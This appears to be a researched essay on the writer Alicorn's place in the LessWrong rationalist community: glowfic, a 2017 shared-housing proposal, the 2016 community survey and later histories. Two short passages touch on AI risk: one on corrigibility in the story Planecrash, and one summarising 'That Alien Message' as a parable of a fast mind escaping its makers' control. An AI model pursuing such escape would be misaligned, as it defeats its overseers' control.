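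The story reverses the alignment problem. AI researchers ask how people with limited means could steer a machine much more intelligent than they are. In Cheliax the gods are superintelligent, but they can send people only brief and unclear messages. As *Review: Planecrash* explains, their followers therefore have to work out how to let themselves be steered by gods they can barely hear. The head of the Chelish church is often frustrated that hardly anyone understands this. She wants them to be corrigible, which AI researchers use to mean willing to accept direction and correction instead of pursuing one's own idea of what one's makers want. The story puts the reader in the AI's position and shows how a servant who sincerely means to obey might still go wrong when circumstances change.

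The story's villains also offer a lesson about AI. They are sane and intelligent, and they are dangerous because they are good at pursuing goals that differ from other people's. A commenter on the review reads much of the book as a metaphor for creating artificial general intelligence. The plot partly supports this reading, since Keltham's hosts are trying to profit from a mind whose knowledge could transform their world, while controlling what it learns about them. Some of the material is explicitly about AI. In *How can I efficiently read all the dath ilan worldbuilding?*, a reader recalls a long passage on how dath ilan reacted when it discovered the AI problem.

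Readers disagreed about how well all this teaches. In the comments on Yudkowsky's announcement, one said that the book and lintamande's other glowfic had given them a much deeper understanding of honesty and trustworthiness, though they could not separate the effects of the two. Another found the format almost unreadable, and a third, after about 15% of the book, kept wanting to read a textbook instead. One commenter blamed role-play in general, saying that its authors do not know where a story is going and cannot revise what they have posted, so small scenes drag on for pages.

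Neither Yudkowsky's announcement nor the review mentions Alicorn. Alicorn has two connections to the book, having helped to create glowfic and having written one, *in color*, with Yudkowsky's co-author, lintamande. Glowfic Wiki recommends *in color* to beginners as the first glowfic that many people read. Lintamande had written many stories in the setting that includes Cheliax before Yudkowsky brought Keltham to it. No source credits Alicorn with the book's ideas about AI, a subject Yudkowsky had been writing about since long before glowfic existed.

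### "Starwink"

One of Alicorn's own stories appears to deal with artificial minds. A commenter on a forum that mocks LessWrong, in a thread listed as *Some nitpicks*, describes "Starwink" as a longer version of Yudkowsky's "That Alien Message". In Yudkowsky's 2008 story, humanity discovers that its world is a simulation run by beings who think far more slowly, and outwits them. The humans stand in for an AI, to illustrate that a mind with enough speed and time could escape makers who thought they controlled it. The commenter finds many LessWrong stories about AI takeover fun and others worth mocking, and had no obvious reason to invent the connection.

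If the description is right, "Starwink" is much closer to AI risk than the vampire novels are, but it retells an argument that Yudkowsky had already made. It also attracted far less attention on LessWrong. A member posted a link to it there in May 2020, ten years after Luminosity began. A later listing shows that the post had 47 points and one comment, compared with 401 points and 176 comments for "That Alien Message".

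## Berkeley, Tumblr and how later accounts remember Alicorn

By March 2014, when Alicorn set up a board for glowfic writers, many of LessWrong's best-known members had stopped posting there. In *History of Less Wrong*, Deku-shrub, Worley and colleagues date the site's peak to 2011–13 and its low point to 2016–17. Most of the causes they give for the decline are successes. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, had enough supporters for Yudkowsky to go back to research. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) was developing and teaching its techniques mostly offline. Prominent writers wanted their own blogs, where they didn't have to consider whether a subject suited LessWrong. An abstract of Alexander (2017), *Comment on 'A history of the rationality community?'*, gives other reasons, including political disagreements and awkward social dynamics.

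Scott Alexander, who had posted on LessWrong as Yvain, started the blog Slate Star Codex in February 2013. Yudkowsky wrote mostly on Facebook, and others went to Tumblr. Members called this scattered network the diaspora.

The community's in-person centre was Berkeley. A commenter under Slate Star Codex's *Mapmaker, Mapmaker, Make Me A Map* (2014) wrote that the formal meetup there had become fairly insignificant, and that a much larger group of people from LessWrong, MIRI and CFAR all knew each other and went to the same parties. *Reflections on Berkeley REACH*, an essay about a community centre in the city, describes how newcomers struggled to get in because much of the socialising happened in private group houses, where people invited those they already knew and trusted. In 2010, residents of the Santa Clara house had told any interested reader to email them. A few years later, a stranger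 who came to Berkeley because of an essay or a novel might have had a harder time meeting anyone.

### A proposal for shared housing

Alicorn's *I Want To Live In A Baugruppe*, posted on LessWrong in 2017, no later than July, proposes a different kind of housing. Many rationalists lived in group houses, and more of them were having children. Group houses suited parents poorly because children fill the spare rooms and some housemates would rather not live with them, even though parents are the people who most need other adults nearby.

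Alicorn wanted housing somewhere between a street where many rationalists happen to live and a student dormitory. A few departures can ruin such a street because nobody friendly controls the houses, and a dormitory has too few kitchens and too little space for adult life. The German word *Baugruppe* ("building group") seemed to fit. Alicorn thought there was easily enough demand for two buildings of ten to twenty adults each, one in the East Bay and one in the South Bay, and half-jokingly hoped that complaining in public would attract a millionaire.

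The wish list included units that people could move between easily during the day. Prices should suit everyone from a penniless coding-school student to a Google engineer, with richer residents subsidizing poorer ones. Residents would share cars, storage and rarely used appliances. They would need a way to vet guests that let someone's brother sleep on the couch without a dozen permissions but also let the group expel anyone doing harm. Alicorn cited Benton House, the Singularity Institute's old house in Santa Clara, as rough proof that twenty rationalists could live together, though the new building would have fewer bunk beds.

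Alicorn also listed obstacles: Bay Area building restrictions, endless argument over trivial details, the difficulty of writing rules for "rules-lawyery contrarians", and the fact that hardly any readers knew how to build an apartment building.

More than fifty people replied to a request for expressions of interest. Many attached conditions that ruled them out, such as staying in Poland, Canberra or Houston, and a few wanted to live anywhere except the Bay Area. Another commenter, drawing on a book about founding ecovillages, warned that most people change their minds when they have to put down large sums. The replies show that the idea was popular but are poor evidence that anyone could have filled and paid for a building.

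The most detailed objection came from someone who had once tried to found a cohousing community. If a group sells the apartments separately, American fair-housing law stops it from choosing its buyers, and investors may buy in and rent to whomever they like. If residents instead own shares in a cooperative, few banks outside New York City will lend to them. A rich benefactor could buy the building and rent it out, but the residents would build no equity, and choosing tenants might also be illegal. Someone pointed out in reply that the law forbids discrimination only on listed grounds, and not being a rationalist isn't one of them. But the law does cover religion and family status, and as another commenter noticed, a building for like-minded people with a tolerance for children comes close to selecting on both.

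Some readers disliked the idea. One said that living only with people from the same community seemed cultish, and another warned that shared homes can attract people who abuse children. Others did not recognise the custom Alicorn described, including a Bay Area resident whose rationalist friends mostly had ordinary living arrangements. By contrast, a commenter on *The Craft and the Community*, a LessWrong post about building communities, blamed much of the misery of parenting on the English-speaking habit of giving each family a separate house and paying strangers for childcare.

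There is no known record of anyone buying or converting a building because of the post. Commenters described a slower method that had already worked, in which friends take over an existing building one apartment at a time. Rationalists had filled a four-unit building called Godric's Hollow this way, with help from a landlord who was a fan of *HPMOR*. In July 2017, a resident of a Berkeley group house linked to Alicorn's post and invited readers to move nearby and form a rationalist neighbourhood around the house. Alicorn had thought a similar arrangement, a street of friends, too fragile. Posts on loneliness in 2019 and on raising children in shared housing in 2021 also link to the proposal.

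The proposal does not mention AI, and the building never opened. If it had opened, cheap rooms near MIRI could have helped people of modest means stay in the area long enough to find AI-risk work, much as Mike Blume had hoped to house interns in 2010. One interested reader asked for a child-friendly house close to MIRI and CFAR.

### The 2016 survey

The best numbers on the diaspora come from a survey that a volunteer ran in 2016. It drew 3,083 respondents, more than twice as many as the previous survey. The respondents were self-selected, not a random sample of the community, and many skipped questions.

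Respondents could tick more than one place where they were active, and 832 ticked Slate Star Codex, 353 LessWrong and 350 rationalist Tumblr. About 85% of those who answered a question about commenting had not commented on LessWrong in the past year. About 20% said seeing other members in person was part of their everyday life (7.6% "all the time" and 12.5% "sometimes"), so group houses can have directly shaped the daily lives of only a minority of these respondents.

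Roughly 2,050 people said how they had found LessWrong, choosing one answer each. The main answers were:

| How respondents found LessWrong | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HPMOR | 542 | 26.4% |
| A link | 275 | 13.4% |
| A friend | 265 | 12.9% |
| Slate Star Codex | 241 | 11.7% |
| There since the Overcoming Bias days | 171 | 8.3% |
| A search engine | 131 | 6.4% |
| Other fiction | 14 | 0.7% |

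*HPMOR* brought in almost forty times as many of these respondents as all other fiction combined. Even if all fourteen who came through other fiction had read *Luminosity*, the novel would account for less than 1% of respondents. It may have brought more people to the site than this suggests, because readers who arrived in 2010 and left before 2016 were less likely to take part, and someone who followed a link from the novel might have answered "a link".

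The survey also asked about particular stories and blogs. The list of stories included *HPMOR* (which 1,103 people had finished), one of its sequels and a *My Little Pony* novel about an AI, but not *Luminosity*. The list of blogs included none by Alicorn. The organiser chose both lists largely from a personal sense of what the community read, with some suggestions from others. The omissions therefore show what one well-connected member thought of in 2016, not how many people had read Alicorn.

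A question about how people first found the community also doesn't show why they stayed, or why a few of them turned towards AI risk. A new member called Daniel, who introduced himself on LessWrong around mid-2012, would have answered "HPMOR", which he found while looking for a different Harry Potter story. He then read the Sequences, settled on four favourite LessWrong authors (Yvain, Muehlhauser, Alicorn and Yudkowsky) and looked for more of their work, including "Luminosity", by which he may have meant either the essays or the novel. By the time he signed up, he wanted to help the Singularity Institute "as much as possible".

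Few readers' accounts come closer than this one to connecting Alicorn with AI-risk work, but Daniel did not say who persuaded him. Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser is more likely to have done so, since both wrote about AI and Daniel had read Muehlhauser's *Facing the Singularity*. Alicorn may have helped keep him reading.

The evidence for *HPMOR* is firmer. The *Timeline of the rationality community* cites a MIRI review that asked nearly everyone who had given the institute more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across it. Four named *HPMOR*, and no comparable figure exists for *Luminosity*.

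When people in the diaspora were surveyed about what a successor to LessWrong should be like, 184 wanted more focus on AI, 454 wanted less and 821 wanted the same amount. Many evidently enjoyed the community without sharing its founder's main concern, or at least without wanting more discussion of it.

### Rationalist Tumblr

There is very little evidence that Alicorn in particular had influence on Tumblr, though members of the community sometimes count it among the places where writers like Alicorn did. No Tumblr posts by Alicorn have been found in public archives or in other people's accounts, nor have follower counts or readers who describe a Tumblr blog of Alicorn's as important to them. It is therefore impossible to say what Alicorn wrote about there, whether the blog was prominent, or whether it ever mentioned AI risk.

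The subject also came up elsewhere on Tumblr. One of its well-known personalities, su3su2u1, had a reputation for criticising both MIRI and *HPMOR* until deleting the account in 2016. Another Tumblr blog, The Unit of Caring, was on the survey organiser's list and had 281 regular readers among the respondents.

In 2014, Slate Star Codex published a map of the rationalist community, drawn as a fantasy continent with blogs as cities. One commenter mentioned "Alicornfic" while discussing the map's fiction region, where MIRI also appeared. Another was amused that MIRI looked like the capital of "Fictionland". Ozy Frantz, a blogger who appeared on the map, joked that colonists from Twitter and social-justice blogs had settled the Tumblr continent and converted its inhabitants with "the Good News of Effulgence".

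The joke works only if readers of the blog knew *Effulgence*, an early glowfic, and associated it with Tumblr, so fiction from Alicorn's circle had an audience there, though this doesn't show that Alicorn's own blog did. Being on the map is also weak evidence, because Slate Star Codex described Tumblr as too big to cover and the choice of whom to include as mostly random.

### Who the histories name

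The LessWrong wiki's history does not mention Alicorn, but it mentions hardly any other contributors. It names Yudkowsky and Hanson as founders and does not name the "prominent writers" who left for their own blogs. Because it leaves out nearly everyone, an omission is not evidence that a contributor was unimportant.

Alicorn's absence from Issa Rice's timeline is harder to explain. "Living Luminously" began between two events that the timeline includes, the first chapter of *HPMOR* in February 2010 and the creation of a critical wiki page about LessWrong that May. Many entries cover founders and grants, but the timeline also mentions two users banned over their downvoting, so Rice evidently did not restrict it to important people. Rice either did not think of the essays or did not think they belonged. However, Rice lists local meetups, group houses and rationalist Tumblr among the topics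 missing from the timeline. People discussed Alicorn's essays at meetups for years, and Alicorn lived in a shared house and wrote about building another, so these omissions make Alicorn's influence especially easy to miss.

*My recollection of how this all got started* is a memoir by someone who joined Yudkowsky's circle on a mailing list around the turn of the century and was persuaded there, years before LessWrong existed, that advanced AI would be dangerous by default. The memoir does not name Alicorn, perhaps because its author says they were busy when LessWrong took off and remember that period hazily. Alicorn was writing the essays at that time.

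The wiki's *List of Blogs*, edited by sapphire and others, is a fairer test because it names about a hundred blogs, many of them obscure. It includes no blog by Alicorn, even in its fiction section, which lists a blog of role-playing logs. But it covers conventional blogs and links to a separate list for Tumblr. Alicorn published essays on LessWrong and fiction on other sites, and such a list could easily miss even a popular writer who did that.

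Press coverage has tended to start with the most famous names. *Rat Traps*, an Asterisk essay on rationalist writing as a literary genre, traces the genre to Hanson's blog and Yudkowsky's forum, and its first example of LessWrong's top writers is Scott Alexander. A journalist would have good reason to start with him, since his Slate Star Codex had 1,137 regular readers in the 2016 survey, compared with 239 for LessWrong.

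Later accounts that credit Alicorn do so for fiction. *My ratings and reviews of rationalist fiction*, posted on the EA Forum, includes *Luminosity* among seventeen long works of rational fiction. It also recommends most of Alicorn's shorter work and calls Alicorn the best writer of rationalist fiction then working. Although many people on the forum care about AI risk, this praise, which comes from an enthusiast for the genre, is for the stories.

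Alicorn may be absent from the histories because Alicorn's influence was small, or because the histories favour founders, institutions and quarrels, which leave dates and documents, over people who made a community pleasant to belong to. The second explanation fits most of the omissions, and Rice's own list of gaps supports it. But although this bias would explain why nobody wrote about Alicorn bringing people to AI-risk work, it isn't evidence that Alicorn did so. That would require someone to say that Alicorn's writing or company had led them to the work, and the people who publicly described their own routes, from Blume to Daniel, gave other reasons or none.

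Alicorn either stayed on LessWrong through the diaspora or later came back. In February 2026, Alicorn's LessWrong profile displayed ten recent comments, none of them about AI risk. The comments are undated, but one quotes a post about the spring 2025 fashion collections. Others concern fluffy pancakes and whether real languages ought to be more complicated than ours. In one, Alicorn describes trying to give $40 to help keep open Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue run by the organisation behind LessWrong, expecting to attend an event there.
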